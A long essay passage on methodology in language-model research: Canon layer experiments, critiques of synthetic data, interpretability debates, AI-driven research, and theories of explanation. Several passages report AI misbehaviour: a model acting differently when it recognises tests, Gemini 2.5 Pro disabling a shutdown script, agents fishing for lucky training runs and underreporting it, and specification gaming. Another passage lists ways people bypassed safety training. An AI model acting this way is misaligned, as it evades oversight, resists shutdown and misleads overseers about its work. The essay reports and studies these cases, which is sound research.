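Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) repeated the comparison with 64 training runs, on models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen of the runs compared transformers with and without Canon layers. In all four combinations of size and data, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average over 13 benchmarks than the best run without them. At 8 billion weights, the model with Canon layers scored 62.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60.6 for the model without them. It reached the other model's final MMLU score after about 720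 billion tokens instead of a trillion, which is 28% fewer. The reduction was 32% at 3 billion weights and 25% at 1.3 billion.

Several other predictions from the small models also held. With Canon layers, gated linear attention came within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet, a related but more complicated design, at every size. Allen-Zhu used improved versions of both. This prediction deserves somewhat less credit than the others, because Allen-Zhu added Gated DeltaNet to the artificial tasks only in a later version of the earlier paper, and the published record doesn't clearly show that the prediction came before the large runs.

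The large runs also showed that a model that predicts text better can be worse at recalling facts from its context. At 8 billion weights, all the fixed-memory models had lower loss on Wikipedia text than the plain transformer. But when Allen-Zhu stated five people's birth years amid 2,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of them, the best fixed-memory model answered correctly 68% of the time, while the transformers did so more than 97% of the time.

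The most striking result from the artificial tasks, that Canon layers double reasoning depth, remains unconfirmed on natural text because no model could reliably answer the question about Bob's birth year, even after a trillion tokens of training. The 8-billion-weight transformers reached about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. With Canon layers, scores rose by 4 to 10 points on BabiLong, a benchmark that hides facts in irrelevant passages, but the scores are noisy and partly reflect retrieval.

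The experiment also departs from the ideal procedure. Allen-Zhu trained each large model at two or three learning rates, but with only one random seed. The transformers with Canon layers also used a reduced form of position encoding, the mechanism that represents where tokens are in the text, so the measured gain reflects both changes. The data and the number of tokens both differed from the earlier test, and Allen-Zhu can't say which difference made the gain visible. The same person also designed the artificial tasks and ran the large tests. Two much larger open models from other teams have since included short convolutions that resemble Canon layers, which shows that other developers think the idea is worth using but doesn't independently measure the gain.

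### Davis's objection

Artificial data make experiments easier to control, but the results may not apply to real language models. The sharpest criticism of this kind concerns another part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, in which Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer only on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. It solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on, and it could also solve problems that needed more steps than any in its training data. They also found that depth matters, since a network with 16 narrow layers solved harder problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many weights. They drew conclusions from results like these about how language models solve grade-school mathematics.

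*An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), describes the problems in the 2024 preprint as nonsense. They ask about quantities such as the number of each ice cream's pineapple, in sentences that all follow one template. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so 7 children with 20 cookies each have 2 cookies in total. Ye and colleagues called their data highly diverse because the harder problems have at least 90 trillion solution templates. Davis replied that this amounts to only a handful of choices at each of 21 steps, far fewer than ordinary English allows.

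Davis also thought that most of the conclusions went too far. Ye and colleagues used probes to show that the model had worked out which quantities depended on which before it saw the question, including quantities it would never need. They took this as a skill beyond what the training data required. Davis argued that knowing the dependencies probably helps the model with its training task, which is to predict every next token. Davis fully accepted one result, that the model learns to give the shortest solution. But Davis denied that a transformer trained only on such problems is a language model, because the training data determine a system's behaviour at least as much as its architecture does.

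In the version published in 2025, Ye and colleagues say they trained from scratch because existing models may already have seen the standard test problems. They kept the numbers small so that a wrong answer would indicate a failure of reasoning rather than a slip in multiplication, and they say the conclusions would hold with a larger modulus such as 2003. They deliberately left out common-sense knowledge, and they do not claim that the findings apply directly to models like GPT-4.

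Davis had anticipated this kind of defence, in which odd problems serve the same purpose as frictionless planes in physics. Davis asked why, in that case, the work was presented as a study of word problems, which are interesting because they involve language and knowledge of the world. A paper about systems of arithmetic constraints modulo 23 would not have prompted the review.

Davis is right about the broad conclusions. The objection is weaker against comparisons of architectures, because an unnatural task can still show which of two networks learns faster, provided that the ranking carries over to natural text. Allen-Zhu tested this for Canon layers in large runs, and much of the ranking carried over. Those runs don't similarly support the claims about mathematical reasoning, which would need their own tests on models trained on ordinary language.

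### Experiments on training data

If data matter as much as Davis says, experimenters should vary them too. Qin and colleagues did so in 2024, training models on text of varying grammatical complexity. As Biderman and colleagues summarise the study, the mix of data determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a hierarchical rule matches the verb to the subject, "keys", while a shortcut might match it to the nearest noun, "cabinet". Biderman and colleagues also cite the study as evidence that a behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data. This sensitivity to data is useful to developers choosing what to train on, but it also means that an effect measured with one dataset may not hold with another.

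Research on memorisation shows why it helps to state a hypothesis before testing it. Pythia's developers predicted that their models would be more likely to memorise passages that came late in training. Their first tests found no effect of order. Other researchers kept the hypothesis and improved the method. Lesci and colleagues confirmed the hypothesis in 2024, and another study did so in 2026. Biderman and colleagues, some of whom worked on Pythia, cite this as an example of good scientific practice.

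The Canon experiments also produced a null result at first and a positive one once the test was more sensitive. Both cases show that a weak experiment can miss a real effect. But a researcher who can always blame a null result on the experiment will never have to give up a hypothesis. Researchers can guard against this by stating in advance how large an effect they expect and how small an effect the experiment could detect.

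In controlled experiments, Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models need to see a passage repeatedly before they can recite it word for word, and findings from the Hubble models in 2026 support this. Many apparent cases of memorisation after a single exposure are reconstructions of common templates. Huang and colleagues also found that recitation relies heavily on the network's general language ability, which would explain why attempts to erase particular passages often damage the whole model. Still, nobody can yet reliably predict, without training a large model, which specific passages it will memorise.

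### Cost and scale

Training one 8-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens took Allen-Zhu about 40,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $100,000. The 64 final runs used about 1.2 million GPU-hours, and preparatory work on the fixed-memory models used about a million more. Because of this expense, Allen-Zhu did not repeat runs with different seeds. If scores at this size varied as much as in the earlier example, comparing two versions would take 32 runs of each and cost $6.4 million.

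A run on the artificial tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less, so researchers can vary many things and repeat the runs. But someone has to build a separate task for each skill, and researchers can't use this method to study abilities that nobody has isolated in a task. Larger runs on natural text would not fully solve the problem either. A model big enough to combine two facts reliably might still perform at chance when it has to combine three, and researchers would need still larger runs to compare architectures on combining three facts.

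Ingredients also interact. Canon layers help the standard transformer a lot and Mamba2 very little, so researchers can't add up effects measured one at a time. Ten ingredients with two versions each make 1,024 possible recipes, and training an 8-billion-weight model with each recipe would cost about $100 million in total. Researchers can try only a few combinations, and they can't choose which ones from the experiments alone.

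## The case that no general theory is needed

Developers can't test every combination of ingredients, yet their models have improved enormously. They start with a recipe that works, change something, keep the change if benchmark scores go up, and fix problems later. Some people conclude that a general theory would be useful but isn't necessary. Some interpretability researchers have stopped aiming for one and now ask only whether a tool solves a particular problem. Others expect AI systems to take over the research.

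### Building without a theory

Nguyen observes that reliability in most technologies comes from scientific understanding, while modern AI has advanced mainly through experiments aimed at better performance. Researchers usually start from a reproducible baseline and explore from there, rather than deriving a prediction and then testing it. Software suits this way of working because anyone with the code, data and weights can copy a success and build on it.

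A developer also only needs to know that a model works, and can test that directly. If the model gives bad answers, more training may fix them whatever the cause. For planning, developers have scaling laws, which are fitted curves that forecast a model's loss.

Biderman and colleagues answer with the history of flight, which they argue became a predictable branch of engineering only after physicists had worked out modern aerodynamics. Early designers adjusted wings by trial and error, and the Wright brothers then measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled tables. But the Wright brothers flew before modern aerodynamics was worked out, so the example also suggests that careful measurement can be enough to get a working machine.

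Without a theory, researchers who measure a system don't know how far their results extend. According to Nguyen, the regularities researchers have found in deep learning hold mostly in closely related settings, and conclusions about which algorithm is best often change when someone widens the experiment. Biderman and colleagues give examples from safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. People have got around it by putting the request in the past tense, by asking in a language with little training data, and by fine-tuning the model on harmless text. A developer who had tested only ordinary requests in English would have thought the training worked.

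Some repairs never address the cause. Google Photos once labelled Black people as apes. After years of trying to fix this, Google stopped the app from recognising primates, and more than a decade later it still can't identify a gorilla.

An engineer could reply that people found these weaknesses by testing, and that developers can add past-tense requests and rare languages to the training data. That is a fair answer for known weaknesses, but we still wouldn't know how many remain. The failures are therefore good evidence that patching is unreliable, but they are much weaker evidence that a theory would have done better, because no existing theory of training could have listed the weaknesses either.

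### The pragmatic and ambitious camps of interpretability

Neel Nanda, who helped work out how a neural network does modular addition, runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It was disappointed with progress in this work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complex environments.

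The team now counts a project as successful if it helps with a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in a current model that stands in for one expected in future models. In one such task, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers try to discover it.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with *steering*, which changes a model's activations as it runs. In its usual form, researchers record the activations $h$ on two contrasting prompts, here one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and take the difference:

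$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h - \alpha v$$

Lindsey's team pushed the model away from "this is a test" by subtracting a direction, and misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better.

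DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. It now thinks this was a mistake, because nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error mattered. The team learned more by testing its prediction that a probe built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false. It still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about.

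Sometimes researchers can explain a model's behaviour without access to its internals. While working through a set of maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This counts as understanding by the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, since the researchers used an explanation to predict behaviour. But nobody could use that explanation to predict which training recipes produce models with the same confusion.

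Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which Gao described in the comments on the post as a personal opinion. For Gao, success means fully understanding how a network works, and researchers can measure their progress toward it with two kinds of test:

- Write explanations of when each feature is active, replace the real activations with the ones the explanations predict, and check that the model performs as well as before.
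- Disable everything outside a proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao nevertheless sees rapid progress. A circuit that researchers found in 2022 for one simple behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't exact, because the team trained new models to have simpler circuits. The work is also a small example of design, since the team changed the training recipe to get models that people could read.

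Gao's main argument against the pragmatists is that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. Gao compares using such a fix to changing software settings more or less at random until a program runs. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes to the model will break the method.

One commenter on Gao's post called full understanding unattainable. The commenter argued that networks learn a great deal of detail from the world, and that a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network to be certain of even one answer. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have made a related argument about complexity. The commenter added that if the aim is only to get more reliable answers, it is unclear how ambitious interpretability differs from the pragmatic kind. The commenter still wanted the ambitious work to continue, because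 it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

Critics worry that the pragmatists' standard excludes valuable research. A commenter on DeepMind's post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for, let alone promised results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that when interpretability has to compete with easier methods that ignore a model's internals, research survives by scoring best on the metric, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding.

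DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It recommends exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the resulting insight makes a difference. That task can be a prediction that might turn out wrong, which both camps would accept as evidence.

Still, the standard could slow progress toward a general science. The team expects stronger justification for work on toy models and tiny language models, because what is peculiar to these models may not carry over to leading ones. Much of what researchers know about how circuits form comes from such small models, including Nanda's own result on modular addition, and few of those studies solved a practical problem.

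### AI systems as researchers

AI systems may find better recipes faster than people can explain them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that they already speed up research. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

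METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came with new understanding of why the methods work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop AI R&D from accelerating, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. *AI Agents Can't Yet Do Open-Ended AI Research* (2026), which is more cautious, names creativity and judgement as current limitations. It adds that computing power or the need for real-world data could slow progress even if AI systems overcome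 those limitations.

The research group Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a technique for post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the human method.

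Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but it also slowed training. The part that followed the rules achieved only 15% over comparable running times. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't fully match it, so the difficulty was in carrying out ideas as well as in coming up with them. The test covered only one task and one human method, and Owen and Bye expect later models to improve quickly.

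The models' reports made their results look better than they were. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by luck more likely. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 3 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report barely mentioned them. Both reports also explained in detail how the new methods worked, but the mechanisms they described had little effect.

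Agents do better when they have a clear score to improve, and have beaten human experts at making small language models train faster. In the company Prime Intellect's version of this task, agents had to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed record at the time was 2,600. The most helpful changes were to the optimiser, such as limits on the size of weights and updates.

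*Fable Is SOTA at CIFAR Speedrun and Specification Gaming* describes a similar contest with an image classifier. Two older models got most of their gains by cutting the training schedule from 10.5 epochs to between 9 and 9.75. The shorter schedule improves the recipe for this network but offers little explanation that would apply to another. Fable introduced new ideas, so there is at least a question of why they work.

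Anyone with enough computing power can check whether a recipe is better by running it several times. Checking an explanation of why it is better means removing the supposed cause to see whether the gain disappears, as Allen-Zhu did with Mamba2, or predicting a setting in which the recipe should fail.

AI systems could in principle run these tests too. They would then be producing a theory, which people would have to check but not invent. Simon and colleagues think overseers will need a theory they can follow. Epoch's experiment gives this view some support, because researchers could not rely on the models' explanations and had to check the models' claims one by one.

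### If recipes began to fail

Suppose developers trained a new model with a familiar recipe, and it did well on every benchmark but then behaved badly in a way nobody had foreseen. Engineers who rely on trial and repair would have to concede that a record of improvement is little evidence of how a model will behave in untested conditions. They could still defend their approach if such failures showed up early and were easy to fix. But trial and error requires errors that people can survive, so the approach would be much harder to defend if the first sign of a failure was serious harm after release.

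The pragmatists would have to admit that their proxy tasks no longer represented the problems that matter. DeepMind's team already warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team also accepts that more foundational research would make sense if advanced AI were very different from today's language models. But unforeseen failures would increase the demand for the team's tools. Anthropic had not expected Sonnet 4.5 to recognize when it was being tested, and partly corrected for this using a crude direction in the model's activations.

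People who would leave the research to AI would have to concede that someone needs to know why a training recipe works. If a recipe failed, they could ask AI systems to find the cause. But if similar systems had designed the recipe, their diagnosis would need independent testing, and the people who approved the next training run would need an explanation specific enough to test.

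## What counts as explaining a learned system

Part of the dispute over interpretability is about what an explanation has to do. Suppose a language model answers "What is seventeen plus twenty-five?" correctly in English but incorrectly in every other language. Four researchers could each give a true explanation of this and still disagree about whether the others had explained anything.

Their explanations might follow four accounts that philosophers of science have developed. The findings in this table are invented:

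| Account | Possible explanation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| General law | Models master a skill in a language only after enough practice in that language, and this model saw few sums outside English | Was this to be expected? |
| Intervention | A hundred times as many Finnish sums in the training data would have raised accuracy from 5% to 60% | What if something had been different? |
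| Mechanism | A circuit adds the numbers, but Finnish number words don't activate it | How does the model produce this output? |
| Unification | The model's spelling and its safety training also fail outside English, for the same reason | What else is this a case of? |

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed the account based on laws in 1948. In their view, an explanation is a valid argument that starts from true premises, including at least one law of nature, and ends with the event to be explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel thought such an argument helps us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected.

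A generalisation can be true without being a law. In Hempel's example, all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, but this doesn't explain why any one of them is bald. Every model a company released last year might fail at sums written in Finnish, but that wouldn't explain any of the failures. Philosophers still disagree about what distinguishes laws from accidental generalisations, and AI researchers have no established law about how much training a skill takes.

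A derivation can also cite something irrelevant. Wesley Salmon imagined a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. We can derive this from the true generalisation that men who take the pills never get pregnant, but he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. James Woodward (1997) rules out such cases by requiring an explanation to show how the outcome would change if the conditions changed.

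Let $C$ be the number of Finnish sums in the model's training data and $E$ the model's accuracy in Finnish. An explanation gives a relation $E = f(C)$ that correctly describes what happens to $E$ when someone changes $C$ and nothing else that affects $E$. The relation need not hold for every change. *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023) gives the example of a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks. Woodward calls a relation *invariant* over the range of changes for which it holds.

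The variable $C$ could equally be an activation inside the trained model, which a researcher changes by patching. Woodward's account therefore favours neither side of the dispute. People who study trained models and people who study training can both answer what-if questions, but about different variables.

Someone who cites a mechanism must also describe its parts and the steps between cause and effect. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Similarly, an experiment that added Finnish sums to the training data would not show how the network adds. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs. Carl Craver considers a famous model of the nerve impulse only a sketch, because it doesn't specify how channels in the cell membrane open and close. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

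In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that no single level of detail is correct. A neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism, but it also has a mechanism of its own. They argue that researchers should therefore choose the level that suits their purpose. They reject the hope, which they find in Sharkey and colleagues' review, that networks can be divided into natural parts.

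Unification comes in two main versions. Michael Friedman holds that an explanation unifies more when its generalisation covers more situations, and Philip Kitcher holds that it unifies more when the same pattern of argument works for more phenomena. Unification helps a developer know where to look for more failures. If the model's arithmetic and its safety training fail in Finnish for the same reason, its other skills probably need testing in Finnish too.

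### "Why does it do this?" and "Why did it come to do this?"

Biologists distinguish proximate from ultimate causes. Changes in a robin's hormones are a proximate cause of its song in spring, and the advantage that singing gave its ancestors is an ultimate cause. Salmon similarly distinguished the mechanisms inside a thing from its causal history.

In their position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain that most mechanistic interpretability neglects ultimate causes. They accept that companies may need to know why a model gave a particular output, for instance to comply with regulations. But they consider it more scientific to ask why the model developed the behaviour.

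The biological distinction doesn't fit networks perfectly, because a robin's growth from an egg and the evolution of its species are separate histories, while a network has one training run that partly resembles each. Still, we can test whether the two questions differ by checking whether answering one also answers the other.

Two models might fail at addition in Finnish because Finnish number words don't activate their addition circuits. One was never trained on Finnish sums, while the other learned to do them but lost the ability when its developers fine-tuned it only on English. The mechanism is the same, but the developers would have to change different parts of their training recipes to avoid the problem next time.

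Two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds could both fail at sums in Finnish because the training data contained too few of them. One might be unable to parse the number words, while the other computes 42 but can't express it in Finnish. To repair these models, someone would need to know the mechanism behind each failure as well as its history in training.

A complete record of a training run would include the final weights, so in principle it contains the answer to both questions, but someone would still have to analyse those weights to find the addition circuit. The final weights are compatible with more than one training history. Answering one question therefore doesn't answer the other, although it can provide evidence. For example, the mechanism of induction heads was evidence about the order in which their parts form.

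Biderman and colleagues' ranking of the questions is harder to defend than their distinction between them. Physiologists can find out how a heart pumps without studying how hearts evolved, and that doesn't make their work less scientific. The ranking makes more sense for people who want to design new models, because they need to know what training will produce.

David Marr, who studied vision, offered a different division, into three levels at which people can understand any machine that processes information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the levels to neural networks, and they also fit the arithmetic example:

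- The *computational* level covers what the machine computes and why that is appropriate. The model adds numbers in English, which helps it predict English text.
- The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents its inputs and what steps it takes. The model might add by rotation, as the small network trained on modular addition did.
- The *implementation* level covers how hardware carries out those steps, here by multiplying matrices on chips.

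Ayonrinde and Jaburi think people already know essentially everything about the implementation level and lack explanations at Marr's other two levels. But all three levels concern how a finished system works, so even complete knowledge of them wouldn't settle questions about its history, such as how the model came to add in English but not in Finnish.

### Prediction without explanation, and explanation without prediction

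Suppose a company's models scored 20%, 30% and 40% on Finnish sums in three successive years. A straight line through these scores predicts 50% next year and may well be right. But the release date didn't cause the improvement, and delaying a finished model by a year wouldn't raise its score.

If researchers instead trained models of several sizes with an otherwise identical recipe, a curve through the scores would show how size affects them. That is a modest explanation by Woodward's standard, but someone who demands a mechanism would say it explains nothing. The curves developers use to forecast loss are often of this kind, since they come from models trained at chosen sizes. So people who agree about how well such a curve predicts can disagree about whether it explains anything.

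We can explain an event well without being able to predict the next one. An asteroid impact explains the extinction of the dinosaurs, but knowing this doesn't let us predict when another mass extinction will happen. Suppose a model can do addition in Finnish until training step 80,000, then loses the ability. Its engineers find that the next batch contained corrupted Finnish text, restart from the last checkpoint without that batch, and find that the model keeps the ability. They have explained the loss and supported their explanation with an experiment, but they can't predict whether the next run will have a similar problem.

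Hempel held that a full explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had taken account of the facts in time. The engineers' explanation might pass this test, since anyone who knew about the batch and its effect could have foreseen the loss, but nobody knew to look. Nanda and colleagues could likewise explain grokking only in hindsight. A predictive science of design needs generalisations that cover many runs and start from facts that people can know before training.

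### Explaining whole systems

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole. They think most research on explainable AI instead divides the problem up, using a separate tool for each situation. One tool, LIME, fits a simple model around a single decision to show which features of the input mattered most. Another identifies what change would have led to a rejected applicant being accepted. These tools are useful, but even many of their results don't show how the system will behave in new situations.

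Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When people stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the label as important doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who systematically studied the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook ask what a similar weakness could do in a system that scans for weapons at an airport. Testing alone can't rule out such a weakness, because there are far too many possible inputs.

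Kästner and Crook recommend strategies from the life sciences. Researchers break a behaviour down into simpler functions, locate each function in a part of the system, and test their account by manipulating the parts or rebuilding them. Their main example is the curve detectors in InceptionV1. These neurons might have recognised only certain curved objects, so researchers tested them on artificial images and found that they responded to curves regardless of colour or fill. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe its algorithm.

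This is good evidence that the strategies work on parts of a network, but much weaker evidence that they can explain whole systems. The circuit covers one function in the early layers of one image classifier, and the CLIP neurons explain only one weakness. Kästner and Crook answer that researchers needn't describe every parameter, that patterns recur within a network, and that findings may transfer between models. They accept that the work will be expensive, and suggest that if it were required, the expense might usefully slow the deployment of risky systems.

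They want to understand the structure a system learned, not the architecture its programmers specified, so their argument is mainly about the safety of existing systems rather than the design of new ones.

### What makes one explanation better than another

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four requirements for its explanations:

- *Model-level:* they concern the network itself, not a larger system that adds tools or a way of choosing words from the network's probabilities.
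- *Ontic:* they refer to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic:* they trace a chain of causes from input to output without gaps.
- *Falsifiable:* they make predictions that tests could show to be wrong.

The definition excludes much useful work. When DeepMind's researchers read Gemini's written reasoning to find out why it disabled a shutdown script, they were explaining its behavior at the level of the system, which doesn't meet the definition. A curve that forecasts loss doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't describe a chain of causes inside the network. People who use this definition and people who want a theory of training can therefore both be right about what they have explained.

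Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. A list of every sum written in English, with its answer, might reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, but it wouldn't describe how the model adds.

Several explanations can meet all four requirements and still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two studies of the same algorithmic task that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. They recommend choosing between conflicting explanations using *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy, simplicity, success with new data, and several that they define mathematically.

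*Co-explanation* measures how well an explanation $E$ connects separate observations. For two observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ it is

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, x_2 \mid E)}{P(x_1 \mid E)\,P(x_2 \mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation predicts that a model has a 10% chance of failing at Finnish sums and a 10% chance of failing at Finnish spelling. If the failures were unrelated, the chance of both would be 1%. If the explanation attributes both to a lack of Finnish data and predicts an 8% chance of both, that is 8 times the chance for unrelated failures, or 3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 8).

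An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit would improve the score

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Suppose the model unexpectedly gets one Finnish sum right. A researcher could add an exception for that sum, but if the exception improves the fit by 5 bits and takes 20 bits to state, the score falls by 15. The formula thus penalises people who rescue a theory by adding excuses.

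By these standards, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit analysis good at producing falsifiable causal explanations but poor at unifying them or deriving laws. Sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary, because a researcher can keep enlarging the dictionary, and some features have little effect on what the model does. They compare listing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They defend interpretability but look partly to the study of training for general laws, suggesting that developmental interpretability and the *Physics of Language Models* experiments could supply them.

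Biderman and colleagues judge theories by six criteria taken from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A good theory makes accurate predictions, doesn't contradict itself, agrees with other established theories, applies beyond the observations that prompted it, makes few independent assumptions, and leads to new discoveries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw on Kuhn, but they don't list agreement with other theories separately. They also measure simplicity differently, by the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

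Kuhn's criteria can favour different explanations of the Finnish failure. The proposed law that skills need practice in each language makes one assumption and covers many models, but its predictions are vague. A circuit might predict this model's answers precisely but give no information about any other model. None of the criteria requires a theory to be about training. Biderman and colleagues argue for that requirement separately, and their argument depends on their view that how a behaviour developed is the more scientific question.

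### Alien concepts and learning opacity

All of this assumes that people can understand the explanations they seek. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a model may use *alien concepts*, which affect its behaviour but which no human could grasp, even with help. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, and they leave open how to define the class.

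If even the weak form is false, they write, mechanistic interpretability can't achieve its aim, and researchers should consider working on something else. As AI systems made more discoveries, the world would increasingly depend on knowledge no human had. Kästner and Crook see little reason to expect this, because scientists have often invented new concepts for unfamiliar things. Past success with organisms is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every neural network will be understandable.

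Some kinds of explanation could survive even if no one could follow a model's mechanism. Researchers could still answer what-if questions by patching a component they don't understand and recording what changes, or by measuring how many Finnish sums a model needs in its training data. A theory of training that predicts only aggregate quantities would also be largely unaffected.

Training may be hard to understand for reasons of its own. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) use *learning opacity* to mean our failure to understand how weights change during training and what results. They argue that more access won't solve the problem, because researchers already have the code, the data and every weight. They attribute it to three properties that networks share with complex natural systems.

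One is sensitivity to starting conditions. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with a simple formula that biologists use for population size:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

A starting value of 0.51 gives a tenth result of about 0.53, but 0.52 gives about 0.996. In neural networks, they emphasise the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. Changing only the parameters of that distribution altered test error by up to 12 percentage points in one published experiment and determined whether training worked in another.

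Training also involves feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the other weights, and the update then changes the next gradient. Stein and Raidl suspect that this is why theorists struggle to find a useful mathematical description of how individual weights develop in realistic networks, and why researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics.

Networks are also sensitive to their training data and its order. In an experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, changing one training image in a way people cannot see reversed a classifier's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. This sensitivity might make unified explanations impossible, but Stein and Raidl know of no study that has tested whether explanations of training still hold when the data change.

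They conclude that some learning opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn. The argument is strongest for individual weights and predictions, and weaker for the scale of the starting weights, which theorists understand comparatively well. Saxe and colleagues calculated how smaller starting weights delay learning in a linear network, and μP includes rules for scaling starting weights with network width.

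Stein and Raidl suggest looking for the right level of *coarse-graining*, which means ignoring fine detail to describe larger patterns. Biologists, for example, can describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall, even though they can't derive a useful formula for the fate of each animal. A similar approach already works for a network's loss. Only experiments can show whether it would work for an ability such as adding in Finnish, and the answer may differ from one ability to the next.

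## Whether findings about one model hold for others

Designers can't examine a model before it exists, so findings about existing models help them only if those findings still hold when the seed, size, data or architecture changes. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares this to a sampling problem. Psychologists who test a few hundred people can at least say which population they hoped to represent, but researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, don't know which other models the finding applies to, because nobody has worked out what a representative sample of language models would be.

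It isn't even obvious what "the same circuit" means. The attention heads within a layer have no natural order, so head 3 in one model has no special connection to head 3 in another. Neurophysiologists have a similar problem with nerve cells in different animals, and compare the cells by function, connections and timing. Trott borrows the idea and proposes five *axes of correspondence*:

- *Function:* parts of both models do the same job.
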